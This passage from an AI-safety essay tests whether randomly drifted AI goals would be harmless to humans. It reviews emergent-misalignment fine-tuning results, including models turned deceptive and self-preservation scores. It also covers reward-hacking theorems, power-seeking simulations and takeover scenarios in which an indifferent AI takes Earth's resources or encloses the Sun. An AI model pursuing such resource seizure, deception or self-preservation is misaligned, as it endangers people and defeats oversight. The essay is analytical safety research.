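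The direction of the shifts is clearer without the subtraction. Averaged over the 13 datasets, the shifts of Mistral's Ministral-3-14B and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B have a cosine of 0.97. Google's Gemma-4-31B became much more deceptive but changed little in other ways, and its shift has a cosine of only 0.52 with Ministral's. Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed, perhaps because the fine-tuning method did not reach much of its unusual architecture.

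Deception also stands out in the component analysis, where it dominates the second component, which holds 9.8% of the variance. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates on the eight questions used by Betley and colleagues. In 68% of these pairs, the models differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour. A single axis describes fairly well how far a model has moved, but it does not fully describe the direction.

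Two other studies compare different models instead of following changes within one. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, scored 24 models on 37 behaviours using 904 realistic scenarios, many with simulated tools or a user who keeps pressuring the model. The first component of the scores explained 60.2% of the variance and the second 7.8%. These shares imply an effective dimension of about 2.6. Models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on nearly all the others.

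The exception was self-preservation, which had a slightly negative weight of −0.113 on the first component. Petrova and Burden take this to mean that better-aligned models show less self-preserving behaviour. But they scored every scenario from 1 for failure to 5 for exemplary conduct, so a negative weight seems to mean that models that behaved better elsewhere behaved slightly worse when their own survival was at stake. With only 24 models, a weight this small is hard to distinguish from no relation. Either way, an AI could become much better behaved in general without becoming more willing to be shut down.

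Differences in capability might explain the pattern without any shared axis of values, because more capable models may do better on most tests. In Petrova and Burden's data, the first component correlated at 0.72 with a general measure of capability, which accounts for about half of its variation. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this explanation on 13 of the company's models with 33 alignment evaluations, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). The first component explained 28.2% of the variance, and 28.8% after they removed the part of each score that capability could predict. If the scores were unrelated, it would usually explain between 15.3% and 20.8%.

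| Study | What it compares | Share on the first component | Effective dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domingues and colleagues | Shifts of 104 fine-tuned models on 8 behaviours | 77.5% | 1.63 |
| Petrova and Burden | Scores of 24 models on 37 behaviours | 60.2% | about 2.6 |
| Jagadeesh and colleagues | Scores of 13 models on 33 evaluations | 28.2% | between 4 and 8 |

The last two effective dimensions are estimates from the published shares. Jagadeesh and colleagues found real but weak structure, with an average correlation of 0.107 between evaluations. Their models all come from one company and share much of their training, so they may differ too little to reveal a strong common factor. Petrova and Burden's models come from nine companies that put very different amounts of effort into safety, and those differences could create a common factor even if the behaviours were unconnected within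 any one model.

### Movement towards better behaviour

If models have an axis from good behaviour to bad, training should also be able to move them towards the good end. Jagadeesh and colleagues tried this with reinforcement learning, replacing 5% of a model's usual training data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction. Compared with a model given the same amount of ordinary training, the new model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that other people had designed or that OpenAI already used, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points.

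The improvement spread well beyond the topics of the training data, much as emergent misalignment does. A model rewarded for good behaviour only in conversations about health did better on 17 of 19 evaluations, including tests of deception and of cheating on impossible programming tasks. When the researchers used the full set of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, they found no significant improvement, so the data alone did not cause the gain. Greater caution explains some of it, since the model trained on good traits refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the ordinary model. But it still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only cases where neither model refused.

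The beneficial training may also have made the model harder to push back toward misalignment. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, its score on a general test of misalignment fell by 0.08, while the score of a model without the beneficial training fell by 0.36. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the second model had not been through this stage of reinforcement learning, and any long period of such training might have had a similar effect.

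Training can therefore move a model substantially in either direction along a shared axis, and the rewards and examples determine which. This symmetry differs from the one in the geometric argument, where strong agreement and strong opposition are equally rare.

### Changes that are neither good nor bad

Ordinary training data can also move a model's values in directions largely unrelated to this axis. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed four small models through the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. At regular intervals they asked the models 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o then judged how far each answer was supportive of, opposed to or neutral on the topic.

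The models first learned to imitate example answers, and this stage largely determined the views they expressed. Training a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an earlier OpenAI model that often avoided taking sides, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38. Most of this rise came in the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of artificial instructions and answers, hardly changed that probability but raised the probability of an answer supporting immigration by 0.15.

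The next stage, in which models learn from pairs of better and worse answers, usually changed their views much less. Bhatia and colleagues found that the better and worse answers in standard datasets express nearly the same values, so training on these pairs does little to change a model's values. The training method still made some difference. With the same data, two methods raised support for action against climate change by 0.20 and 0.27, while a third left support almost unchanged and raised opposition by 0.10.

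These results are evidence against isotropic drift, but they don't suggest that models move towards hostility. The models moved quickly towards the views in their training data, and different datasets led to different views. If an AI kept learning from new data, its values could change unpredictably because the data did, but the changes would still reflect what people and other AIs had written.

### What random noise does

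Nadaf's test of a random vector is the closest of these experiments to the geometric argument. The vector had no effect, as near-perpendicularity predicts. In 5,120 dimensions, a random vector typically has only 1.4% of its length along any given direction. To push the model towards misaligned answers as hard as the strongest dose did, a random vector would have to be about 70 times as long, and adding a vector that long would probably leave the model unable to write sensible text. Random noise in the activations is therefore unlikely to turn a model against people.

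But the noise did not make the model indifferent to people either. The original model gave no misaligned answers before or after Nadaf added the random vector. As in the random-walk models of drift, its agreement with human values would fade only after many such changes, and none of these experiments ran long enough, or used enough noise, to test that.

The experiments on bad training data are also biased, because researchers chose data they expected to make models worse. The results show that training can easily make models behave badly, but not how often drift would do so. The harmless data in the study by Domingues and colleagues left behaviour almost unchanged on average. Even bad data do not always make models worse. Nadaf's models, fine-tuned on insecure code, gave misaligned answers only 1.8–5.2% of the time, no more often than models trained on the educational version of the code.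 Nadaf also cites a 2026 study by Schreiber and Goldstein in which emergent misalignment mostly did not appear in openly available models.

Bad behaviour is also weaker evidence of hostility than it may seem. A model that gives dangerous advice might be imitating a reckless author, which fits Nadaf's preferred explanation. Such a model may give no weight to whether the advice hurts anyone. If a model does have goals, imitation would still affect where they could drift. A model that learned from human writing had to represent malicious people as well as kind ones, so it does not have to build a reversed version of human values from scratch.

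The other difficulty is that all the tests measure things humans care about. Nobody tests whether fine-tuning changes a model's preferences among arrangements of pebbles on a distant planet. If goals have thousands of other dimensions, the measured behaviours could account for only a small part of the total change, and the low effective dimensions in the table would apply only to that part.

If the main axis found by Domingues and colleagues is the direction of human values, and it holds 77.5% of the variance in the measured behaviours, then the typical cosine between a change in a model's goals and human values depends on how much of the total variance in its goals those behaviours account for. If they account for half, the cosine is about 0.62. If they account for 1%, it is about 0.09, which is still nine times the chance level of 0.01 in a space of ten thousand dimensions. The cosine falls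 to the chance level only if they account for about one part in eight thousand. No existing experiment measures what share they account for.

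## Whether an AI with unrelated goals would leave humans alone

Suppose the first three premises are true and drift leaves an AI with a goal almost exactly perpendicular to human values. Premise 4 is still needed to infer from the near-zero cosine that the AI is indifferent to humans. To conclude that people are safe, the argument must also assume that an indifferent AI would leave them roughly as they are.

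Both steps have the same problem. A cosine measures how similar two goals are across a whole list of outcomes, but a capable AI brings about only the outcome it ranks highest.

### The AI's favourite outcome

Here are the utilities that an AI and humans give to four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | AI utility | Human utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −2 | −4 |
| B | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| C | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
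| D | −2 | −1 | 2 |
| Total | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both lists of utilities average 0 and their products add up to 0, so the correlation between the two goals is exactly 0. An AI that can choose any of the four outcomes picks A, the worst one for humans. If A is unavailable, the AI picks B, the best one for humans, so we can't predict from the correlation alone whether the AI's choice will be good or bad for humans.

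If an AI's goal is random, every possible outcome is equally likely to be its favourite, so humans get a random draw. Suppose there are a million outcomes and their utilities for humans follow a bell curve. The best outcome for humans is then typically almost five standard deviations above the average. An AI whose goal has a cosine of 0.5 with human values would choose an outcome about 2.4 standard deviations above the average for humans, and one with a cosine of −0.5 would choose an outcome about as far below. With a cosine of 0.001, the outcome would be average for humans in expectation, but any single AI's choice would typically be about one standard deviation above or below average.

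A near-zero correlation between an AI's goal and human values does not protect humans if most of the outcomes the AI could bring about are bad for them. A random goal is neutral only relative to the average possible outcome, and the present is not average, because hardly any of the possible ways to arrange the matter on the Earth's surface include living people. If humans die out in 999 of every 1,000 outcomes that an AI could bring about, a random goal leads to extinction with a probability of 99.9%, even though its correlation with human values is still close to 0. The true proportion is unknown and depends on how someone divides the future into outcomes.

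### Different goods from one budget

Two unrelated goals can conflict if they need the same scarce resource. Suppose an AI wants only computers, humans want only homes, and both computers and homes need electricity. If we write each goal as a pair of weights, the first on computers and the second on homes, the AI's goal is (1, 0) and the human goal is (0, 1), so the two are perpendicular. But if the supply of electricity is fixed and all of it is in use, the AI can power more computers only by taking electricity from homes.

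The cosine reflects this if we first remove the part of each goal that no change can affect. The total amount of electricity is fixed, so we subtract each goal's average weight from its weights. The AI's goal becomes (0.5, −0.5) and the human goal becomes (−0.5, 0.5). Their cosine is now −1, so the two originally perpendicular goals are exactly opposite when the total is fixed.

With more goods, the cosine moves back towards 0 but the conflict remains. Suppose that n goods share the budget, the AI wants only the first and humans want only the second. Subtracting the average weight, 1/n, from every entry leaves a dot product of −1/n, and the squared length of each goal becomes 1 − 1/n. The cosine is therefore

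−(1/n) / (1 − 1/n) = −1/(n − 1).

With ten thousand goods, the cosine is −0.0001, a hundred times closer to 0 than the typical cosine of a random direction. But an AI that maximises its one good takes the whole budget and leaves nothing for the other 9,999.

The cosine does not reflect this because it measures changes for humans against the largest change possible, which is gaining the entire budget. If the budget starts out evenly divided, humans have one ten-thousandth of it. Losing that share leaves them with nothing, but the change is tiny on this scale. Something similar may be true of the real world. The Earth intercepts only about half a billionth of the sun's light, so humanity could lose all the sunlight it depends on and the loss would still be negligible compared with what the sun could provide.

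Conflict over resources arises only when there isn't enough for everyone. An AI could run its computers on spare electricity without depriving anyone, until the spare supply ran out. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gives the example of one person who wants all things to be red and another who wants all things to be cubes. A world of red cubes could satisfy both. But if either project might fail for lack of energy, the two people are probably at odds.

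### The projected angle

Karwowski and colleagues make the same correction for learning agents. The discounted times in an agent's occupancy measure always add up to the same total, so time is a budget too. Say a robot has ten discounted steps to divide between sweeping and charging. A reward for sweeping and a reward for charging are perpendicular as written, but in practice they are opposites because any time spent on one is unavailable for the other.

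The occupancy measures that an agent's policies can produce form a polytope, a solid with flat sides. The projected angle is the angle between two rewards after removing their components perpendicular to the space containing this polytope. Those components cannot affect how a reward ranks policies.

Even this angle can mislead, because it doesn't account for the solid's walls. An agent that increases its reward as fast as it can moves straight in the direction of its goal until it meets a wall. It then slides along the wall in a direction that still raises its own reward but may lower someone else's.

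Suppose the toy world allows health and wilderness to improve by 15 units in total, and human values are again (4, 3). An AI with weights (1, 2) agrees fairly closely with humans (the cosine is 0.89). Starting from today, it adds two units of wilderness for every unit of health until it reaches the limit, with health up by 5 and wilderness up by 10. The human score is now 50. The AI can still raise its own score by trading health for wilderness one unit at a time, but each trade lowers the human score by 1. After five trades, the gains in health are gone and the human score is 45. If the AI can push health below today's level, the human score keeps falling. Another 45 trades bring it back to where it started, and any further trades leave humans worse off than they are today.

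To see how often this happens, Karwowski and colleagues simulated agents in small environments, including grids, grids with a cliff edge and branching trees. The agents optimised proxy rewards, each a blend of the true reward and a random one, with increasing intensity. The experiments produced 30,400 data points, and the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. A fall was less likely when the projected angle was small and more likely when the agent optimised harder.

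That percentage depends on the chosen environments, and most of the proxies contained some of the true reward, so it is not the probability of harm from a perpendicular goal. A theorem in the same work is more relevant. If the projected angle is at most θ, optimisation cannot lower the true reward as long as the proxy's gain per unit of movement is at least sin θ times its maximum. For a perpendicular goal, sin θ is 1, so the guarantee holds only while the agent moves straight towards its goal, which leaves the true reward unchanged. The guarantee ends when a constraint first forces the agent to change direction.

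An agent that stops when the guarantee no longer holds avoids any fall, and this worked in all the experiments. But stopping early lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. An AI that pursued its own goal would have no reason to stop.

### Attributes missing from the AI's objective

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models what happens to the things an AI's objective leaves out. In the model, the world has several attributes, and humans are better off when any of them increases. A resource constraint limits how high the attributes can go together, so raising one eventually means lowering another. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value. The AI's objective covers only some of the attributes, and the AI keeps optimising until it approaches the best score on that objective that the constraint allows.

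Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. The proof is that if an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the AI could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise something it cares about, so the world would not yet have settled.

This may not be a disaster, since the minimum could be tolerable. The second theorem gives the conditions under which humans end up below any level of utility one cares to name:

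- For any level of human utility, the feasible states that reach it form a bounded set. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

Given some technical assumptions, the first condition holds if returns diminish strongly, meaning that the human benefit from spending another unit of resources on an attribute shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows.

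Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The designers can measure revenue easily and engagement with some effort, so they tell the system to maximise only those two. If all four attributes start at 5, their total is 20, the most the constraint allows. If none can fall below 0, the system raises revenue and engagement to about 7.1 each and reduces diversity and well-being to 0, which lowers the total to about 14.

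The system's objective gives the four attributes weights of (1, 1, 0, 0) and the designers' values give them weights of (1, 1, 1, 1), so the cosine between the two is 0.71. The system still does harm, even though humans value everything it pursues. The first theorem also covers an AI whose goal is unrelated to human values, because the proof doesn't depend on humans valuing what the AI maximises. It requires only that the AI's projects draw on the same resources as the things humans value.

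The result depends heavily on the assumption that every attribute competes with every other. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the AI cannot change the omitted attributes, humans benefit from its gains too. Humans can also benefit if they revise the objective often enough and the AI wastes nothing. But an AI that had drifted away from human control might not let people change its goal.

### Why almost any two goals conflict somewhere

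*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general theorem that makes no assumption about resources. It calls two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. When an agent can use any stochastic policy, meaning one that chooses actions with set probabilities, two reward functions are hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them is trivial. A trivial reward function gives every policy the same value, as a completely indifferent agent would.

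The reason is easiest to see if an agent can also toss a weighted coin at the start to decide which policy to follow. Two rewards that never conflict must share a best policy and a worst policy. Suppose humans consider a third policy as good as a 60% chance of the best policy and a 40% chance of the worst, while the AI considers it only as good as a 40% chance of the best and a 60% chance of the worst. A gamble with even odds of the best and the worst is then better than the third policy for the AI but worse for humans. To avoid every such conflict, humans and the AI must agree on the value of every policy.

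Restricting the agent to a finite list of policies can remove the conflict, but restricting it to policies that are nearly optimal under its own reward does not. For example, consider a household robot that can only choose which rooms to clean, and whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. A reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom never conflicts with the owner's values. A reward for the attic alone does, because cleaning the attic then scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. Skalse and colleagues show that for any reward and any finite list of policies, a different, nontrivial reward avoids conflict with it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) slightly corrects the conditions by requiring that the policies' occupancy measures not all lie on a single line.

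The theorem about stochastic policies applies to goals with a cosine of 0.99 as well as to perpendicular ones, and to any two people who disagree about anything. It therefore rules out a guarantee of harmony but doesn't show that an AI with perpendicular goals is especially dangerous. Skalse and colleagues also caution that some conflicts are harmless. For example, a policy that solved climate change would rank low under the reward of a robot learning to wash dishes and high for humans, but nobody would expect the robot to discover that policy.

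### Unrelated agents on a grid

Simulations can show whether conflict between unrelated goals is common or merely possible. *Instrumental convergence* (Harris and Suo, 2022) describes experiments with two agents on a grid, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI. Each agent receives a reward that depends on both agents' positions. The researchers gave the agents many random goals. For each goal, the human agent first learned its best behaviour while the AI moved at random. The researchers then froze the human's behaviour and let the AI learn its best response, to represent an AI that learns far faster than people.

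They measured each agent's power in a given position as the reward it could expect from there on, averaged over many goals. For example, an agent has more power at a junction than at a dead end. If unrelated goals led to unrelated interests, the positions that gave the AI more power would be neither better nor worse for the human.

On a 3 × 3 grid, the correlation between the AI's power and the human's was 1 when they always had the same goal. When their goals were independent, it was about −0.5, so positions that gave the AI more options tended to leave the human with less power. This happened even though the agents could pass through each other. It was probably because the human's rewards depended partly on the AI's position, and the human could not adapt to what the AI did.

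Harris and Suo then gave the agents identical goals some of the time and independent goals the rest. The correlation between the agents' power reached 0 only when the correlation between their rewards was about 0.2. A random goal in ten thousand dimensions would practically never have a cosine that large with human values. But the 0.2 figure comes from one tiny grid and one way of mixing goals, so it is not a general threshold.

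The researchers repeated the experiment in a maze with 31 open cells, using only independent goals. They varied how far ahead the agents planned, and whether the agents could occupy the same cell:

| Agents | Correlation of power, sharing a cell allowed | Correlation of power, sharing a cell forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Forbidding the agents to share a cell made short-sighted agents less opposed, because both did better by keeping out of each other's way, but it made far-sighted agents more opposed. The far-sighted AI had the most power in positions where it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor, although its goals had no connection with the human's. This advantage appeared fairly abruptly as the agents' planning horizon lengthened.

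These results are some of the most direct evidence against Premise 4, but the design makes conflict more likely. A human agent that never adjusts to the AI is easy to harm, as the researchers acknowledge when they describe the set-up as a limiting case. Negative correlations between the agents' power also show only that the agents prefer different positions, and don't measure how much the human loses.

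Harris and Suo themselves warn against using the correlation between rewards to measure real-world alignment. An AI's rewards could closely match a human's overall but be highest where the human's are lowest. The AI would then seek out those positions, just as the AI in the first example picks outcome A.

### What an indifferent AI would take

A near-perpendicular goal can include strong preferences about what happens to humans, as long as those preferences mostly cancel out. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models an AI that is indifferent in a stricter sense and gives no weight to humans at all. The model divides the universe into regions, one of which contains humans, and the AI chooses the strategy with the highest total utility across regions. The AI is indifferent to a region if that region's utility is the same whatever happens there.

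Resources connect the regions because the AI can extract them in one and use them in another. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan a cheap lunch if it always returns the resources it uses and at some point yields extra. Building solar panels is an example, since the panels eventually return the energy used to make them. If a cheap lunch in the human region would let the AI achieve more elsewhere, then every optimal strategy takes resources from that region. Even an AI with no hostility toward humans would then take their resources, because leaving them alone would mean achieving less elsewhere and gaining nothing in return.

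An AI that cares somewhat about the human region may still take matter from it. In one version of the model, the AI can destroy a useful unit of matter in one region to create a useful unit in another. If it gives the human region a weight of 1 and another region a weight of 3, it loses 1 and gains 3 with each transfer out of the human region. The AI will trade and cooperate with humans only if it gains more that way than by taking what they have.

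An AI with a random goal would rarely be indifferent to what happens where humans live. Isotropic drift gives some weight to nearly everything, including how matter is arranged there, so the AI would have preferences about the region itself as well as a use for its resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect an AI with preferences about a region to interfere heavily there, and they think the result is unlikely to suit humans.

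In *But why would the AI kill us*, Soares makes the same case without mathematics. Soares argues that an AI could use the sun and the living world as well as the rest of the universe, provided that living things yield more energy than it takes to harvest them. This is in reply to the common objection that the Earth holds too little of the universe's energy for an AI to bother with. Even if the AI never touched living things, it might enclose the sun to collect its light, and the Earth would freeze.

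Soares also argues that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a real rival to the first. Killing people would probably be easier than watching them forever. People's usefulness wouldn't protect them for long either. When cars replaced horses, the number of horses fell dramatically, and many of the remaining horses are alive because some people like them.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that an AI takeover could well kill billions of people, but he thought other causes were more likely than complete indifference combined with a desire for resources: rival AIs might seize resources from humans to win a war, fairly weak AIs might kill people to secure a takeover, or an AI might have a specific preference incompatible with human survival, such as wanting to turn the Earth into a data centre. He also found it more plausible that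 rapid industrialisation would ruin the climate than that an AI would enclose the sun. The rest of his reply depends on whether an AI might care about humans very slightly rather than not at all.

The war example matters for the geometric argument because it doesn't require the AIs to have any feelings about humans. Two AIs whose goals are perpendicular to human values, and to each other, could still fight over the same resources.

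### Would most goals call for taking everything?

The case for resource conflict assumes an AI that always wants more and takes every worthwhile opportunity to get it. Grace doubts that most AIs would be like this, for three reasons.

An AI might pursue a goal without maximising it. A thermostat pushes a room towards a chosen temperature, but it doesn't seek resources to do this better. A household robot could tidy well by following a huge set of rules for what to do in each situation, and those rules wouldn't lead it to seek more power. Grace argues that buyers would often prefer such systems if maximisers tended to cause damage.

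A goal might also be easy to satisfy, so more resources would add nothing. Or it might concern only the near future. A chess player who cares only about winning the current game has no reason to spend time building a fortune.

These are good reasons to doubt that every AI would seize everything. But easily satisfied and short-term goals are hard to reconcile with the geometric argument. A goal whose direction is equally likely to point anywhere has some weight on nearly every feature of the future, including its most distant parts, so it would almost never be about a single chess game. If drift tended to leave AIs with modest goals, it would favour some directions over others, and the 1/√n rule would no longer apply. Grace's point about systems that don't maximise avoids this problem, but it counts against Premise 1, since an AI that follows a set of rules may have no overall goal direction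 that explains its choices.

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) criticises the mathematical arguments and distinguishes three claims: that power would help agents with many different goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that many would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad achieve many things, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no risk of being caught, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law matter too. Showing that power is useful to an AI therefore does not show that the AI would take power however much that harmed others.

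Thorstad applies this to Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model. The weight on the human region is an input, and designers would probably make it large. The AI would then move resources into the human region instead of out of it. Designers could also limit how much utility the AI can gain from extra resources, or have it discount any action that people would probably judge catastrophic. Thorstad thinks advocates of the argument have to show that such remedies would fail.

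Thorstad does not dispute that a completely indifferent AI would treat humans badly, and points out that someone who cares little about coffee beans grinds them to powder every morning. The objections are reasons to expect that designers would give an AI some concern for people or some respect for moral limits, so that it would not be indifferent. These may be good reasons, but they don't show that an AI would be harmless if drift had erased everything its designers put in and left it indifferent.

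Tarsney takes a position between the two sides. Under fairly weak assumptions about an agent's goals, Tarsney proves that power is useful for most of them, so the claim contains "at least an element of truth". But no measure of this generally useful kind of power can rank every pair of options. One option might give an AI more control over factories and another more control over laboratories, and we couldn't predict which it would choose without knowing its goal. We could predict its choice much more confidently if one option offered absolute or nearly absolute power, because that would serve almost any goal. In the scenario that the geometric argument is meant to make less frightening, an AI already controls most of the world's resources, so it is close to having such an option.

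## Whether a very small concern for humans, or against them, would matter

In n dimensions, a goal that has drifted at random typically has a component of about 1/√n along human values, and this component is as likely to point against humans as for them. With ten thousand dimensions, its size is about 0.01. Even a weight this small might lead a very powerful AI to spare humans, since that could take only a tiny fraction of the resources it controlled, or to harm them on purpose if the weight were negative. Much depends on how quickly the AI's returns diminish as it devotes more resources to any one aim.

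### How an AI divides its resources

Suppose an AI has weights of 4 on health and 3 on wilderness, and 25 units of resources to spend on them. If its utility is linear, each unit spent on health adds 4 to its utility and each unit spent on wilderness adds 3, so it spends all 25 on health. Wilderness would get nothing even if its weight were 3.99.

Suppose returns diminish, and the AI's utility is 4 times the square root of its spending on health plus 3 times the square root of its spending on wilderness. The best plan is to spend 16 on health and 9 on wilderness. At that point, a little more spending on either would add the same amount of utility, so the AI gains nothing by moving resources between them.

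The same reasoning works for any number of aims. If an aim has weight aᵢ and already receives xᵢ, giving it more resources adds utility at the rate aᵢ/(2√xᵢ). The best plan makes this rate equal for every aim, so xᵢ is proportional to aᵢ². The squared weights of a goal direction add to 1, so each aim's share of the resources equals its squared weight. If a weight is negative, the AI uses that share to push the feature down.

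If one of n aims is "humans survive and do well" and the AI's goal direction is random, that aim gets an average of 1/n of the AI's resources, whether returns are square-root or linear. With square-root returns, nearly every AI spends a little on humans. With linear returns, an AI spends everything on the aim with the largest weight, ignoring sign, so one AI in n spends everything on humans and the others spend nothing on them. In both cases, half of the AIs that spend anything on humans spend it against them.

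Between these two shapes, the share falls slowly at first and then very fast. Here is what an aim of typical weight gets when there are ten thousand aims:

| Utility from spending x on an aim | Share of resources |
|---|---|
| log x | 1 in 8,000 |
| √x | 1 in 10,000 |
| x^0.75 | about 1 in 30,000 |
| x^0.9 | about 1 in 10 million |
| x^0.95 | roughly 1 in a trillion |
| x (linear) | 0 |

### The price of sparing the Earth

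Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, works out what it would cost an AI that had enclosed the Sun to leave a gap for the Earth. The Earth has a radius r of about 6.4 million metres and is about 150 billion metres from the Sun, a distance d. Its share of the sunlight is the area of its disc divided by the area of a sphere with radius d:

πr² / 4πd² = (r/2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

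With square-root returns, the typical share of 1/n is larger than this for n up to about 2.2 billion. The leftover component varies from one AI to another, so the cut-off is gradual:

| Dimensions (n) | Typical share ÷ price | Chance of a positive component large enough to pay | Chance of an equally large negative one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 220,000 | 49.9% | 49.9% |
| 1 million | 2,200 | 49% | 49% |
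| 2.2 billion | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 10 billion | 0.22 | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| 1 trillion | 0.002 | about 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | about 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |

If the AI had to choose between giving the full amount needed and giving nothing, it would give the full amount whenever the share it would ideally give was at least a quarter of that amount. That raises the limit to about nine billion dimensions.

The limit also depends on how much an AI would give up by sparing humans. Christiano, replying to *But why would the AI kill us*, guessed that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. The AI would mainly save time, since he thought keeping the Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month. With his estimates, the limit is between a billion and a trillion dimensions. Yudkowsky also notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts.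 That is only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output, but it covers the energy to keep bodies running, not to maintain a living planet.

Yudkowsky does not find these small fractions reassuring. A fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune equal to the Earth's share of sunlight is about $77, and Arnault will not send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it. Yudkowsky adds that even if Arnault gave away $77 at a time at random, he would run out of money before he had done three billion things, and there are far more possible things than that. The fortune would cover about 2.2 billion such gifts, which equals the limit on n because both are 1 divided by the Earth's share of sunlight.

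Part of the disagreement is therefore about how many separate concerns an AI would have. If its concern were spread evenly over everything conceivable, humans would get far too little. But a real AI's memory is limited, and if it valued the world through a few million concepts, it would have far fewer concerns than the number at which humans' share becomes too small. A low effective dimension, which also counts against the geometric argument, would help humans if the AI's concern is for them rather than against them.

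If the AI gives human welfare a small negative weight, it can harm people with as few resources as it would need to help them. The opposite of "humans survive and do well" might be that humans no longer exist. An indifferent AI could bring that about anyway, so a small negative weight would make little difference. But if the scale of human welfare continues below extinction to lives of suffering, the AI would keep people alive and miserable, which would take about as much sunlight as keeping them happy.

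With square-root returns and ten thousand dimensions, nearly every drifted AI has a goal whose cosine with human values is close to 0, yet half of these AIs would use about a ten-thousandth of their resources to make humans worse off. This weakens the geometric argument as a reason for reassurance, because an AI could be cruel to humans without having a goal close to the opposite of human values.

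### Slight preferences and small budgets

An AI that gives humans a small weight may spend nothing on them. In a forum discussion of AI takeover, one participant argued that someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents would buy only peaches, rather than spend 1% of their fruit budget on apples, and that an AI with linear utility would act the same way. The participant thought that sparing the Earth might mean losing a galaxy the AI could otherwise have reached, and that this would be an enormous loss however many other galaxies there are.

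Another participant replied that some concerns do work like budgets. Even people who mostly care about total welfare probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. An AI with this kind of concern would accept small losses to avoid harming existing beings, however many resources it gained. The participant also conceded that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to treat existing humans specially.

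An AI could have diminishing returns on one goal and linear returns on another. Suppose it gets utility a√x from giving x units of resources to humans, and b from each unit it uses for paperclips. It gives resources to humans until the utility of one more unit, a/(2√x), falls to b, which happens at x = (a/2b)². This amount does not depend on the AI's total resources, provided it has at least that much. As the AI expands from one star to a whole galaxy, the human share shrinks towards zero, but humans still get the same amount, and they survive if it covers their needs.

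Developers might be able to influence the shape of an AI's utility function. On Rob Wiblin's podcast, the philosopher Will MacAskill argues for training superintelligent AIs to be very risk averse. An AI whose utility was the square root of its resources would value a guaranteed quarter of all resources as much as a 50% chance of getting everything and otherwise nothing, so it would have less reason to gamble on a takeover. But risk aversion alone would not make an AI spend anything on its small concerns. If its utility is the square root of its total score, it avoids gambles but still spends everything on the aim with the largest weight, because that makes the total as high as possible. For small concerns to receive resources, returns have to diminish for each aim separately.

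Sparing humans could also require an AI to give up much more than the sunlight calculation suggests. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* lists several cases in which a small motivation would not be enough. An impatient AI might lose a lot from even a short delay. If several AIs were competing in an industrial race and could not coordinate, keeping humans alive might take a substantial fraction of any one AI's resources. An AI might also make mistakes, or have too little capacity to pursue small sources of value. Impatience would also help humans in one way, because an impatient AI would gain less from a slow takeover and be more willing to make a deal.

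### Is concern for humans one coordinate or many?

The toy model's most important assumption is that a single coordinate stands for "humans survive and do well". *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues against this assumption. It distinguishes giving an AI some human-like values from giving it all of them at a low weight. The toy model describes the second case, in which the AI acts on the full set of values once returns on its other aims have fallen. Yudkowsky and Soares expect something closer to the first.

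Suppose a good human life requires ten separate things, such as freedom, company and contact with the real world, and a random goal gives each an independent weight that is equally likely to be positive or negative. The probability that all ten are positive is 1 in 1,024, compared with 1 in 2 for a single coordinate. With twenty requirements, it is about one in a million. All the weights being negative is just as unlikely. Most drifted AIs that used some resources on humans would therefore promote some of what people need and work against the rest, and one badly wrong weight could be enough to ruin a life.

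Yudkowsky and Soares give examples of how a slight preference for "free people getting what they want" could go wrong. An AI might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes. They also expect an AI's other preferences to distort the small one. People who want to preserve nature might still remove parasites that eat their hosts alive, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans might also alter them.

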